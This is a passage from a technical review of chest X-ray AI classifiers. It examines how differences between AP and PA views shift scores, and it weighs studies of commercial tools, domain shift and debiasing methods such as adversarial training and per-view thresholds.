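This AUC gap cannot explain the large sensitivity differences Pereira and colleagues found. If scores are normally distributed, a fall in AUC from 0.822 to 0.803 would lower a sensitivity of 75% by about 3 points at the same specificity. The two networks are different, and the gap for a single disease may be larger than the average. Still, a shift in scores between views would reconcile the results, because it can change sensitivity by 30 points without changing the AUC within either view.

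The pooled AUC also exceeds both within-view AUCs. At 512 pixels, the within-view AUCs average 0.811 when weighted by the number of films, so comparisons between AP and PA films seem to add about 0.014 to the pooled AUC. The same calculation for the 224-pixel version gives 0.015. These estimates are rough because the right weights differ from label to label.

Age shows the same pattern as view, with an AUC below the pooled figure in every age band. *CLARiTy* notes that several of the diseases are less common in patients under 40, so age helps to rank the films in much the same way as view does. Age is unlikely to explain the view pattern, since AP and PA patients in the NIH collection have almost the same average age. The pattern is absent for sex, with AUCs of 0.825 for men and 0.824 for women at 512 pixels.

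### Adapters for foundation models

Many newer classifiers start from a foundation model. Researchers leave this large network unchanged and train a small addition, called an adapter, to turn its features into disease scores. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this with Rad-DINO, a foundation model for chest films. They trained on about 332,000 films from MIMIC-CXR and tested on resampled sets from a further 33,000.

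The simplest arrangement had no adapter and passed Rad-DINO's summary of the whole film directly to a linear classifier for each of eight labels. The second arrangement processed the summary with a small network first. The third, attention pooling, used features of individual patches from four depths of Rad-DINO and learned how much weight to give each patch for each disease.

Attention pooling performed best on all eight labels. For pneumonia, the AUC on all test films was 0.79 with no adapter, 0.81 with the small network and 0.86 with attention pooling. The performance gaps between views mostly shrank in the same order. For atelectasis, however, the gap was wider with attention pooling than with no adapter. For pleural effusion and pneumothorax, the choice of adapter had little effect on the gaps between patient groups or views.

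The gaps narrowed although all three arrangements still carried almost complete information about the view, with probes recognising AP films at an AUC of at least 0.999. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with race, which was hardest to recognise from Rad-DINO's early layers even though those layers produced the largest performance gaps. They conclude that researchers have to measure the gaps directly for each disease and cannot infer them from how well a network recognises a group.

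The narrower gaps do not show that the classifiers relied less on view, because a bonus does not change AUC within a view. Gupta and colleagues also measured each gap as the difference from the overall AUC, which a bonus can raise or lower. Their comparison includes side views, which differ far more from AP and PA films than those differ from each other, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with AP and PA films. The results support the more modest conclusion that richer features helped most on the views where the simpler classifiers were weakest.

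### Inpatients and outpatients in Boston

AP films from an outpatient clinic may differ from the inpatient AP films on which a network was trained. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*, trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, which they describe as inpatient films from a Boston hospital. They tested it on 259,361 films from veterans treated as outpatients in the same city and, for comparison, on MIMIC-CXR films from 293 patients held out of training.

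Within each view, Chandrashekar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in AUC between the two hospitals. The label that differed most was enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widened outline of the heart and the centre of the chest. Performance also dropped on the veterans' AP films for problems of the lung lining other than effusion. The researchers suspect these problems were too rare in both collections for a reliable result.

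The lack of significant differences is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers could easily have missed a sizeable drop once they had divided the films of 293 patients by view and by disease. They also compared AP films from one hospital with AP films from the other, which tests how well performance within a view carries over to new patients. Chandrashekar and colleagues did find that performance varied considerably between views. They attribute this to some diseases needing a particular view for diagnosis, and do not test whether the network used view as a shortcut.

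The researchers suspect that the inpatient collection has more portable AP films, which tend to be less precise, and that the veterans were less acutely ill and had better films, but they measured neither difference. If both suspicions are right, an AP film is a weaker sign of severe illness in the outpatient clinic than in the hospital, and a classifier that learned from inpatients to score AP films higher would raise the clinic's scores too much. Measuring specificity on the veterans' AP films would show whether this happens.

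Their results also depend heavily on the labels. They ran two programs on the veterans' radiology reports and scored the same network against each set of labels. For cardiomegaly, the AUC was 0.753 with labels from CheXpert and 0.862 with labels from its successor, CheXbert. For pneumonia, the AUCs were 0.683 and 0.755. These differences are several times the gap between AP and PA films in the NIH test set. If a program mislabels a larger share of the reports on bedside films, perhaps because radiologists word them differently, the classifier will appear to do worse on AP films even if it does not.

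Researchers can also divide films by where the patient received care. In *The Subgroup Imperative*, Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined gaps in performance between care settings, patient groups and diseases. Care setting overlaps with view but isn't the same thing, so performance could differ between departments even if it didn't differ between views.

### Grouping patients by earlier risk

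Wang and colleagues also grouped the films by the risks they had predicted from earlier discharge summaries. They trained an image classifier on about 167,000 MIMIC-CXR films and tested it on about 21,000 films of other patients. The table gives its results for edema.

| Measure for edema | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.812 |
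| Sensitivity at a shared threshold | 25% | 39% | 52% |
| Specificity at the same threshold | 99% | 96% | 87% |
| Sensitivity with specificity set to 95% in each group | 60% | 45% | 30% |

With a shared threshold, the classifier detected twice the share of edema cases in high-risk patients as in low-risk patients, but it also raised false alarms on 13% of edema-free films in the high-risk group, compared with about 1% in the low-risk group. When Wang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each group to keep false alarms at 5%, the classifier detected twice the share of cases in the low-risk group as in the high-risk group.

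High-risk patients had higher scores whether or not they had edema. A similar shift by view would produce the edema gap that Pereira and colleagues found, but here the specificities are available and confirm the shift.

The AUC was lower in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest for 12 of the 13 labels, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. It fell from 0.942 to 0.876 for pleural effusion and from 0.831 to 0.738 for atelectasis. For pneumonia it hardly changed (0.708 and 0.693), perhaps because the notes predicted that label poorly, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.75 for edema. View alone happens to give similar AUCs in the NIH collection, 0.58 for pneumonia and 0.75 for edema.

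Risk estimated from notes reflects severity more closely than view does. View depends on both hospital routine and whether the patient could stand, while the notes describe the patient's diagnoses and treatment. When Wang and colleagues used a simpler model based on individual words, the most useful words for edema included "failure", "congestive" and "furosemide", a drug that removes excess fluid.

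The notes also have no effect on how the film looks, so any difference in scores between risk groups must originate with the patients, although their condition may affect how radiographers film them. A difference in scores between AP and PA films could come from the patient or from the technique.

Even so, the estimate measures severity only indirectly, because it gives the risk of one label and ignores everything since the last hospital stay. A previously fairly healthy person who arrives in shock could count as low-risk, and someone with stable heart failure who walks in for a check could count as high-risk for edema. The study also left out patients with no earlier stay.

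A classifier can have a lower AUC in high-risk patients without using a shortcut. Someone with long-standing heart failure may have an enlarged heart and congested vessels even on a day without edema, and a careful reader would also find that film harder to judge. The same difficulty may explain part of the drop in AUC in Wang and colleagues' matched pairs, described earlier, from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion and from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax.

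Wang and colleagues did not divide the risk groups by view. High-risk patients probably had more AP films, so part of the rise in their scores may come from the view rather than their illness. Comparing high-risk and low-risk patients among AP films alone would remove that part. Comparing AP and PA films among patients of similar risk would come closer to isolating the effect of the view, though patients filmed in bed might still be sicker when the film was taken.

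## Hospital evaluations of AI tools on portable and standing films

Hospitals usually buy software with a preset threshold, so doctors see a yes or no for each disease, and the number of errors at that threshold matters more than the AUC. When researchers have tested these tools on hospital patients, false alarms have often been more common on portable films. This has four likely explanations. The images may be poorer, or the patients may have more diseases or ones that are harder to recognise. The reference standard, the method used to decide who really has the disease, may be less reliable for bedside patients. The tool may also raise its score because of the view itself.

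### Two commercial tools compared with CT

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial tools at a referral hospital in Ankara. The test used 1,707 films (1,378 PA and 329 portable AP) from 1,680 adults who also had a chest CT scan. The scan had to be within 14 days of the film, or within 2 days for effusion, consolidation, pneumothorax and edema, which can change quickly. The median gap was one day.

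Radiologists looked for each abnormality on the CT scan, then decided whether it was visible on the film. They confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT but judged only 1,981 (55%) visible on the film. Sensitivity was the share of these visible abnormalities that a tool detected. Specificity was calculated from cases where CT showed no such abnormality. The analysis left out abnormalities that only CT could show. The radiologists saw the tools' answers only after finishing their own assessments.

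The researchers do not name the tools, which they ran at the manufacturers' default thresholds. "Airspace disease" in the table combines consolidation and other opacities, edema and atelectasis. The last row is calculated from the published counts, sensitivities and accuracies.

| Measure | Tool A, PA | Tool A, portable AP | Tool B, PA | Tool B, portable AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity for airspace disease | 94.8% | 82.1% | 94.4% | 86.1% |
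| Sensitivity for effusion | 85.6% | 82.6% | 72.3% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy for effusion | 86.8% | 78.0% | 89.6% | 66.8% |
| Specificity for effusion | about 87% | about 73% | about 94% | about 91% |

Tool A's false alarm rate for airspace disease rose from 5% on standing films to 18% on portable films, and tool B's rose from 6% to 14%.

Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues emphasise that tool A kept its sensitivity for effusion on portable films, while tool B lost more than 25 percentage points. But tool A's false alarm rate doubled, from about 13% to 27%. If the scores follow bell curves, these figures correspond to a fall in the AUC for effusion from about 0.94 on PA films to 0.86 on portable films for tool A, and from 0.94 to 0.80 for tool B. Both tools were worse at recognising effusion on portable films, and their thresholds determined whether this led mainly to false alarms or to missed cases.

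A higher score for portable films cannot explain the effusions that tool B missed, since it would have made the tool detect more of them. It also cannot explain the lower AUC within portable films, which such a shift would not affect. It could still explain some of the extra false alarms, especially for airspace disease, for which the researchers report specificity by view but not sensitivity.

The reference standard probably didn't cause most of the false alarms, because CT determined which patients were disease-free in both views. Atelectasis is a partial exception, because the film and the scan could be up to 14 days apart, and a collapsed area that a tool correctly flagged might have re-expanded by the time of the scan. The standard for missed effusions is more subjective. The radiologists judged whether an effusion was visible on the film after seeing the CT scan, and they may have accepted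 fainter effusions on portable films. But most of the effusions they judged visible on portable films were detectable, since tool A detected 83% of them.

The remaining explanations are poorer images and sicker patients, and the study cannot separate them. The published percentages imply 279 CT-confirmed effusions on the 329 portable films, or 0.85 per film, compared with 0.29 per PA film. A patient with fluid on both sides could count twice. Patients with this much fluid often have partly collapsed lungs, which makes a film harder to interpret. All the patients had needed a CT scan, so the sample probably contains more complicated cases than usual.

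Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues attribute the lower performance to the quality of bedside films and how patients are positioned. They expect human readers to have the same difficulty, but did not test any. Tool B's 45% is lower than the 67% and 82% in the two studies of patients lying down mentioned earlier, although the patients and methods were different.

### Films with several findings

A 2023 study by Plesner and colleagues provides better evidence on multiple diseases. They tested four commercial tools on films from 2,040 patients at four Danish hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, lists the tools as Annalise Enterprise CXR, SmartUrgencies, ChestEye and AI-Rad Companion. Thoracic radiologists set the reference standard with access to each patient's earlier and later images.

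The tools' specificity for airspace disease was 85–96% on films with no findings or only one, but 27–69% on films with four or more. Specificity for effusion fell from 95–100% to 65–92%, while specificity for pneumothorax hardly changed.

These drops are much larger than the difference between PA and portable films in Ankara. At the midpoints of the ranges for airspace disease, specificity is about 42 percentage points lower when a film has many findings. If the share of such films were 20 to 30 percentage points higher in the portable group than in the PA group, that alone would produce the gaps seen in Ankara. This comparison is rough because the tools and reference standards differ. Films with many findings are also more likely to be AP films, so a tendency to score AP films higher could have contributed to the Danish result.

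The Radiological Society of North America's news report *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* states that only three of the four tools could analyse AP films for effusion. All three missed a subtle effusion on the report's example AP film. Plesner concluded that radiologists generally outperform AI on the wide variety of patients seen in practice.

### Pneumonia in patients with febrile neutropenia

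In *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied 413 patients with a fever and very few neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, at a hospital in Seoul. Most of the patients had blood cancers. The researchers applied a commercial tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR 2, to 525 films. Standing patients had PA films taken on the fixed machine, and patients who were lying or sitting had AP films taken on the portable machine.

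| | Fixed machine (PA) | Portable machine (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 146 | 379 |
| Films with pneumonia | 24 (16%) | 104 (27%) |
| AUC | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 79.5% | 63.3% |

The tool raised false alarms on 37% of pneumonia-free portable films and 20% of pneumonia-free fixed-machine films, although the AUCs were almost equal. This could happen if the tool gave portable films higher scores, and the size of the gap is consistent with that explanation. The odds of pneumonia were 1.9 times as high on portable films, the same ratio as in the NIH collection. By the formula applied earlier to the NIH classifier, a tool that had learned exactly this association between portable films and pneumonia would have a specificity of about 67% on portable films, close to the actual 63%.

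The same formula predicts a sensitivity of about 94% on portable films, higher than the actual 88.5%. But with only 24 cases of pneumonia on fixed-machine films, the sensitivity there could be anywhere from 74% to 100%, so the prediction is very uncertain. The developers also trained the tool on other films, in which the link between view and pneumonia may have been weaker or stronger.

Age may also contribute to the difference between machines, since specificity was 79.8% in patients under 60 and 52.7% in older ones. Age could explain the whole difference only if about 1% of the pneumonia-free patients at the fixed machine were 60 or over, compared with 61% of those with portable films, and such a split is very unlikely.

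Hwang and colleagues suggest that shallow breaths, awkward positions and existing lung damage such as scarring or emphysema caused the extra false alarms, and their study cannot rule these out. All the patients had the same kind of emergency, which narrows the differences in severity, but staff still chose the machine according to the patient's condition.

The reference standard was less strict than in Ankara. Two thoracic radiologists decided who had pneumonia from the medical records, laboratory results and images, and only 122 of the films were paired with a CT scan taken within three days. Some apparent false alarms could therefore be real pneumonias that the radiologists missed. This probably doesn't explain most of them, because specificity was no better (59%) among patients with a CT scan. But the researchers did not divide that group by machine, so the reference standard could still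 have been more accurate for one type of film, portable or fixed-machine, than for the other.

Five general radiologists also read a random half of the films. Their sensitivity and specificity both averaged 75%, compared with 87% and 65% for the tool on the same films. The radiologists' specificities ranged from 45% to 88%. These results combine the two machines, so they do not show whether the radiologists also raised more false alarms on portable films. Hwang and colleagues published all their data except the images, so others may be able to check this.

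### COVID-19 on portable and fixed machines

Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, found that a research network performed almost the same on films from portable and fixed machines. They tested the network, trained earlier at the University of Chicago, on 5,893 more patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.68 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.71) on 4,165 portable films and 0.69 (0.65 to 0.73) on 1,728 films from fixed machines. These intervals are consistent with a difference of a few hundredths in either direction.

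The reference standard was a laboratory test for the virus, so poor bedside images could not affect who counted as infected. But some infected people have clear lungs, and no classifier could identify them from signs of disease on a film. An AUC of 0.68 is low, and the many undetectable cases may hide a difference between portable and fixed machines in how well the network recognises visible disease. On an earlier test set, where the overall AUC was 0.76, performance did differ significantly between the two types of machine.

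The tool could have given portable films higher scores even though the AUCs for the two machine types were nearly equal, and the researchers did not report sensitivity or specificity by machine. The pooled AUC was 0.67, slightly below both separate AUCs. Higher scores on portable films would have this effect, because infection in this group was less common on portable films (11.3%) than on fixed-machine films (15.0%). But the differences between the pooled and separate AUCs are small enough to come from rounding.

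The researchers cropped each film to a rectangle around the lungs, which removed many printed markers and much of the shoulders. But the experiments with view classifiers showed that the lungs still carry traces of the view. Nearly all the portable films came from Canon machines and most of the others from GE machines, so the study compared manufacturers as well as views. If one manufacturer's machines produced better images, that could have offset the greater difficulty of the cases filmed on them.

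One small test does rule out a learned link between view and disease. *Application of an Artificial Intelligence Trilogy to Accelerate Processing of Suspected Patients*, a study of a hospital quarantine station, describes a network whose developers removed all AP films before training, so it could not have learned that these films were more or less likely to show disease. The network detected 55 of 59 COVID-19 cases on PA films from a public collection but only 5 of 11 on AP films, judged against one radiologist's reading.

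A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few AP films. The network may have done badly on them because they differed from its training images, because the image quality was poorer, or because the disease looked different in those patients. All 70 patients had COVID-19, so the test could not measure false alarms.

### Pneumothorax in patients who are not upright

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, grouped films by the patient's posture instead of by view. They tested version 1.2 of Annalise CXR, a commercial tool, on 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR. For simple pneumothorax, which does not push the heart and windpipe to the side, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.968 for the 595 examinations of patients lying or half-sitting. For tension pneumothorax, which does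 push them aside and is more dangerous, the AUC was 0.997 overall and 0.995 for patients lying or half-sitting.

The researchers had decided in advance that only an AUC drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, so they concluded that the tool was resilient to posture. That margin is generous for a tool with an AUC of 0.981. The drop of 0.013 for simple pneumothorax raised the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.9% to 3.2%. The overall figure also includes patients who were not upright, so a direct comparison with upright patients might show a larger gap. However, the 95% interval for the drop, adjusted for multiple comparisons, just includes zero.

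The tool's better results on upright patients may also come partly from side views, whatever the quality of the frontal film. The tool could use every image in an examination, and the researchers classed any examination with a side view as upright. As with COVID-19, the AUC does not show whether posture raised or lowered all the scores.

Three thoracic radiologists set the reference standard by reading the films, with access to earlier and later images and any CT reports. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists may have missed small pneumothoraces in patients lying down, which would make the tool look better on those films than it was. Nine of the 11 researchers, including Seah, worked for the tool's maker or were on secondment to it.

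A later test of the same software version suggests that this concern is serious. Seah was again among the researchers, and CT was the reference standard. In *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied 1,404 trauma patients in Melbourne who had an AP film lying down and a CT scan within 24 hours, with a median gap of 1.4 hours. Nearly all the films were taken on a fixed machine, so although they were AP films, few were portable.

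| Finding confirmed on CT | Sensitivity, tool | Sensitivity, radiologists | Specificity, tool | Specificity, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 39.2% | 33.1% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Collapse of part of a lung | 36.1% | 10.8% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Rib fracture | 41.1% | 32.4% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| Collarbone fracture | 55.7% | 54.4% | 97.2% | 99.8% |

The radiologists' figures come from reports they wrote during normal care, before the CT scan and without earlier images. They missed two thirds of the pneumothoraces. Many of these were probably small, although Gipson and colleagues did not record their size. Radiologists may have seen some cases of partial lung collapse but left them out of the report because other injuries were more urgent.

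A person reading the same film also misses most cases of pneumothorax, which suggests that the tool's low sensitivity is partly due to the patient's posture and the limits of the film. This result also shows how much a reference standard based on films can overstate performance on patients lying down.

The tool raised only two false alarms for pneumothorax in more than 1,200 patients without one, so it was not scoring these AP films too high for that disease. Its AUC was still 0.926, so a lower threshold would have detected more cases but raised more false alarms. The result would look much the same if the tool had learned to lower its pneumothorax score on AP films or if many of the pneumothoraces were small. Without standing films for comparison, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

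### Results by view in regulatory summaries

Regulators could make such comparisons routine. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes information on cleared medical software, reproduces the US rule for tools that move urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist. The rule calls for analyses by relevant confounders, such as imaging equipment. It does not name the X-ray view, though view is an obvious candidate.

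The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Annalise Enterprise, a newer product from the maker of Annalise CXR, in April 2025. In tests on 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks, it had an AUC of 0.984 for pneumothorax and 0.977 for effusion (FDA, 2025). The effusion test included patients lying down and standing, but performance may differ for patients lying face down, according to the FDA summary. The summary does not give separate results for AP and PA films or for different postures.

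In the tests for the FDA, sensitivity for pneumothorax was 91% to 97%, depending on the threshold, compared with 39% for the earlier software in Melbourne. The software versions, thresholds, patients and reference standards differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of posture. Radiologists' annotations determined who had a pneumothorax in the tests for the FDA, while Gipson and colleagues used CT.

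Another cleared tool, qXR-PTX-PE, detects pneumothorax and effusion on both AP and PA films. Its summary from Innolitics mentions consistent results across age and gender but doesn't mention consistency across views. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System* describes a cleared tool intended only for PA films. This restriction avoids the problem of different performance on AP films but excludes most patients too ill to stand.

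Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, compared a commercial tool with CT in 940 patients at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital. The tool's sensitivity for effusion ranged from 69% to 91% across hospitals, and its specificity from 81% to 95%. They list the mix of AP and PA films and of portable and fixed machines among the possible reasons. They do not report results by view, so the contribution of view to these differences is unknown.

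## Trials of ways to remove or use view information

Some remedies try to stop a classifier from using the view. Others set different thresholds, or different cut-offs for a measurement, for AP and PA films. Removing view information has usually slightly reduced accuracy on films from the training hospital. In a trial that also tested the classifier at another hospital, it raised accuracy there, but the evidence for that gain is weak.

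### Training against an opponent

Janizek and colleagues first measured how well a small network could predict the view from a classifier's pneumonia score. They then used this network as an adversary in training, so that the classifier learned to make the view harder to predict from its score.

They first trained the classifier on CheXpert in the usual way. Next they froze it and trained the adversary to guess the view from the pneumonia score. After that the two networks took turns. The adversary trained on the whole collection while the classifier stayed fixed, and then the classifier took one small step while the adversary stayed fixed. At each of its steps the classifier minimised

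−log *p*(true labels, given the film) + log *p*(true view, given the pneumonia score).

The label term of the classifier's loss falls as its disease predictions improve, and the view term falls as the adversary assigns a lower probability to the true view. Making the adversary wrong every time would not work for long, because it could learn to reverse its answers. The only lasting solution is a pneumonia score with the same distribution on AP and PA films. The penalty covers only this score, so the scores for the other 12 labels can still depend on the view.

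After this training, the adversary could guess the view no better than chance. Janizek and colleagues compared the result with three older methods.

- **Matching.** They deleted disease-free AP films until pneumonia was equally common in both views. This removed 77,117 films, about 40% of all the frontal films.
- **Reweighting.** They kept every film but changed how often training drew it, so that pneumonia was equally common in both views.
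- **View as an input.** They gave the last layer the true view as an extra number, so that the classifier would not need to work it out from the picture. For testing, they replaced this number with its average for every film.

The table gives the average AUC for pneumonia and its standard deviation over three training runs.

| Method | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 ± 0.016 | 0.703 ± 0.016 |
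| Adversarial training | 0.747 ± 0.013 | 0.739 ± 0.001 |
| Matching | 0.684 ± 0.036 | 0.689 ± 0.024 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 ± 0.049 | 0.648 ± 0.038 |
| View as an input | 0.793 ± 0.008 | 0.715 ± 0.016 |

Adversarial training lowered performance by 0.044 at the training hospital and raised it by 0.036 at the other one. The p-value for that gain is about 0.06, calculated from the published averages and spreads of three runs per method. The gain was also measured on only one pair of collections, and another pair could give a different result.

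A further experiment makes it more likely that the gain came from having the adversary guess the view. When the adversary guessed the patient's age instead, the external AUC was 0.695, no better than with standard training, so adversarial training by itself evidently does not help a classifier at a new hospital.

The size of the gain is also plausible. The higher scores that a classifier learns to give PA films at Stanford would lower its AUC on MIMIC-CXR by roughly 0.03 to 0.06, assuming that the scores are normally distributed and that pneumonia was more common on AP films in MIMIC-CXR to the same extent as in the NIH collection. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of view in MIMIC-CXR.

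The loss at Stanford is harder to explain, because on the same assumptions a bonus of the ideal size would add less than 0.01 to the pooled AUC there. The classifier may have had to suppress real signs of disease, since anything typical of bedside patients, such as fluid or a collapsed lung, helps the adversary predict the view. Chance may also have contributed, as the internal test set had only 100 films with pneumonia.

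### Why the older methods did badly

Matching and reweighting performed poorly in this comparison, but the idea behind them is probably sound. The weights were mild. Training drew AP films with pneumonia about 1.15 times as often as before and PA films with pneumonia about 0.6 times as often, and the frequency of disease-free films hardly changed. These changes seem unlikely to explain the 0.106 drop in AUC on films from the same hospital. The results also varied widely between runs, which suggests that training was unstable. Matching discarded many films but none with pneumonia, and its AUC fell by just as much.

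Supplying the view as an input did not reduce performance at Stanford, but the external gain of 0.012 is well within the variation between runs. The method is limited because the network can still detect the view from the image. Setting the view input to its average removes only the part of the bonus that the network had tied to that input.

Janizek and colleagues also tried networks that were not pretrained on everyday photographs, because pretrained networks already separate the two views. The results were worse. One such network scored 0.783 on CheXpert, close to the standard result, but only 0.599 on MIMIC-CXR.

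### Hiding the view from the features

Pereira and colleagues tried to remove view information earlier in the network, from the features used to calculate all 14 disease scores. Their method, gradient reversal, uses a network with three parts: layers that produce the features, a disease classifier and a view classifier.

Training normally adjusts every part in the direction that reduces the errors. Here the view classifier still learns to guess the view as well as it can, but the layers that produce the features receive its corrections with the sign reversed. They therefore change in whatever direction makes the view harder to guess, while they also learn to help the disease classifier. In symbols,

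loss = disease error (features, disease classifier) + view error (view classifier) − view error (features),

where the brackets show which parts of the network each term adjusts. The reversed term had a learning rate one tenth as large as the others, so it pushed more gently.

During training, Pereira and colleagues also gave the view classifier the film's true disease labels. In the NIH collection, 88% of the films labeled with edema are AP. Without the disease labels, signs of fluid in the lungs would therefore help the view classifier predict AP, and the reversal would train the network to remove those signs from its features. When the view classifier already has the edema label, signs of fluid add much less to its prediction. The reversal then mainly penalizes features that separate AP from PA films of patients with the same diseases, such as the position of the shoulder blades.

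Janizek and colleagues used an adversary without disease labels, so it penalized the classifier for differences in scores between views even if the disease was more common in one. This does little harm for pneumonia at Stanford, where the prevalences differ by less than 2 percentage points. It would be harmful if 20% of AP films and 5% of PA films showed disease, because even a perfect classifier would then score AP films higher on average.

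Conditioning on the labels only partly solves the problem, because a label records whether edema is present but not how severe it is. If bedside patients have more severe edema, signs of severe edema still indicate the view, and the reversal still discourages the network from using them.

The gap in the table is the difference in sensitivity between AP and PA films, in percentage points.

| Label | Gap before | Gap after | AUC before | AUC after |
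|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 39.2 | 31.3 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Edema | 37.5 | 13.2 | 0.905 | 0.876 |
| Consolidation | 34.4 | 17.5 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| Fibrosis | 32.0 | 6.3 | 0.823 | 0.799 |
| Hernia | 27.6 | 3.2 | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| Pneumonia | 24.3 | 24.2 | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| Effusion | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| Average of all 14 | 18.2 | 9.7 | 0.846 | 0.837 |

The average gap nearly halved, and the average AUC fell by 0.009. The AUC for predicting the view fell from 0.993 to 0.612. For edema, the network found more cases on PA films (69% instead of 52%) and fewer on AP films (82% instead of 90%), as one would expect from removing a bonus for AP films. Edema and fibrosis, each strongly associated with one view, had the largest losses in AUC.

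Pneumonia was an exception, as the network still found 79% of cases on AP films and 55% on PA films. Pneumonia may be easier to see on the AP films in this collection because the bedside patients have more extensive disease, or the features may still contain more information about the view than an AUC of 0.612 suggests. Pereira and colleagues measured that AUC with the same view classifier that the features were trained to defeat, and withheld the disease labels it had received in training. A new probe trained on the finished features might do considerably better. The same doubts apply to infiltration, which kept a gap of 31 points.

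The way they chose the final network also makes the method look better than it is. They saved a version after every 6,400 films, more than 100 versions in each run, and kept the one with the highest AUC minus sensitivity gap. They made this choice on the same films they used to report the results, whereas they chose the ordinary network by its disease error alone. This selection is unlikely to explain falls of 24 points or more, as for edema, fibrosis and hernia, but it could produce some of the smaller ones. They also did not report specificity by view or test the network at another hospital, so it is unknown whether false alarms evened out or whether the features transfer better.

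### Cropping and masking

A simpler way to hide clues is to cut them out of the film before training. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried this for race, which networks can also recognise from chest films. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert. In one version of the films, they masked everything except the lungs and a margin around them. In another, they cropped the films to a rectangle around the lungs.

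Masking reduced the external AUC for disease from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping left it almost unchanged at 0.738 and lowered the AUC for predicting race from the network's features from 0.623 to 0.593. Sutariya and Petersen conclude that a classifier can become fairer without becoming less accurate, but their evidence for greater fairness is mixed. The average difference in disease AUC between race groups narrowed on CheXpert (from 0.078 to 0.068) but widened slightly on MIMIC-CXR (from 0.033 to 0.035).

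They did not measure how well the network could still recognise the view, which cropping to the lungs probably would not hide.

### A threshold for each view

Giving each view its own threshold requires no retraining. In the earlier example of a classifier that adds 0.95 to every AP score, raising the threshold for AP films from 0.95 to 1.90 would return sensitivity and specificity to their values on PA films. This corrects only the part of a performance gap caused by shifted scores. It would not have made tool B in Ankara better at telling effusion from other shadows on portable films.

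In 2024, Lotter tried to reduce differences between race groups in underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely declaring a patient healthy. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter chose a separate threshold for each view and that the gap shrank. A hospital can choose thresholds this way without knowing any patient's race.

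Sutariya and Petersen summarise Lotter's work as showing that view is one of the main things networks use to recognise race. If a classifier gives bedside films higher scores, a shared threshold will miss more disease in a group that has fewer of them. Sutariya and Petersen left side views out of their own data because of Lotter's findings, so some of the effect may come from differences between side and frontal films rather than between AP and PA films.

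Lotfinia and colleagues' results suggest that setting a separate threshold for each view would leave much of the race gap in place. They trained 117 chest classifiers, one for each combination of nine public networks and 13 findings, and gave each a single threshold. Within each of the two hospitals with records of race, no classifier's AUC differed by race to a statistically significant degree. The false alarm rate did differ significantly by race in 107 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR films, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 disease-free films, and in 54 on CheXpert films, typically by 6.

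Lotfinia and colleagues then compared race groups within the same hospital and the same view. The average difference in false alarms was still significant for 102 classifiers, compared with 114 when they held only the hospital constant. This small drop may come from the smaller groups, in which differences are harder to confirm. View therefore cannot be the main reason for the race gap in these classifiers. They recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of adjusting it.

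Hospitals could also use a separate classifier for each view. Neither classifier could gain from recognising the view, because all its training films would share it. But each would have fewer examples to learn from. In the NIH collection, a PA classifier would have about 280 films with edema instead of 2,300, and an AP classifier would have about 33 with a hernia. Each classifier would also learn the prevalence in its own view, so the advantage from view information would return if someone ranked both sets of scores on one list. Training on PA films alone avoids that, but Pereira and colleagues point out that patients who cannot stand would then get little benefit.

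### A different cut-off for heart size

Magnification makes the view matter when judging whether a heart is enlarged, even if the disease is equally common on AP and PA films. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) allows for this explicitly. It gives a general-purpose image-and-text model tools that outline the heart and lungs and calculate the cardiothoracic ratio. The system then reports an enlarged heart if the ratio is at least 0.50 on a PA film or 0.55 on an AP film.

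Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 would put far fewer healthy people above it. If the ratios of the Korean volunteers filmed lying down in 1980 had a standard deviation of about 0.04, around 10% would exceed 0.55, compared with 40% to 50% for 0.50.

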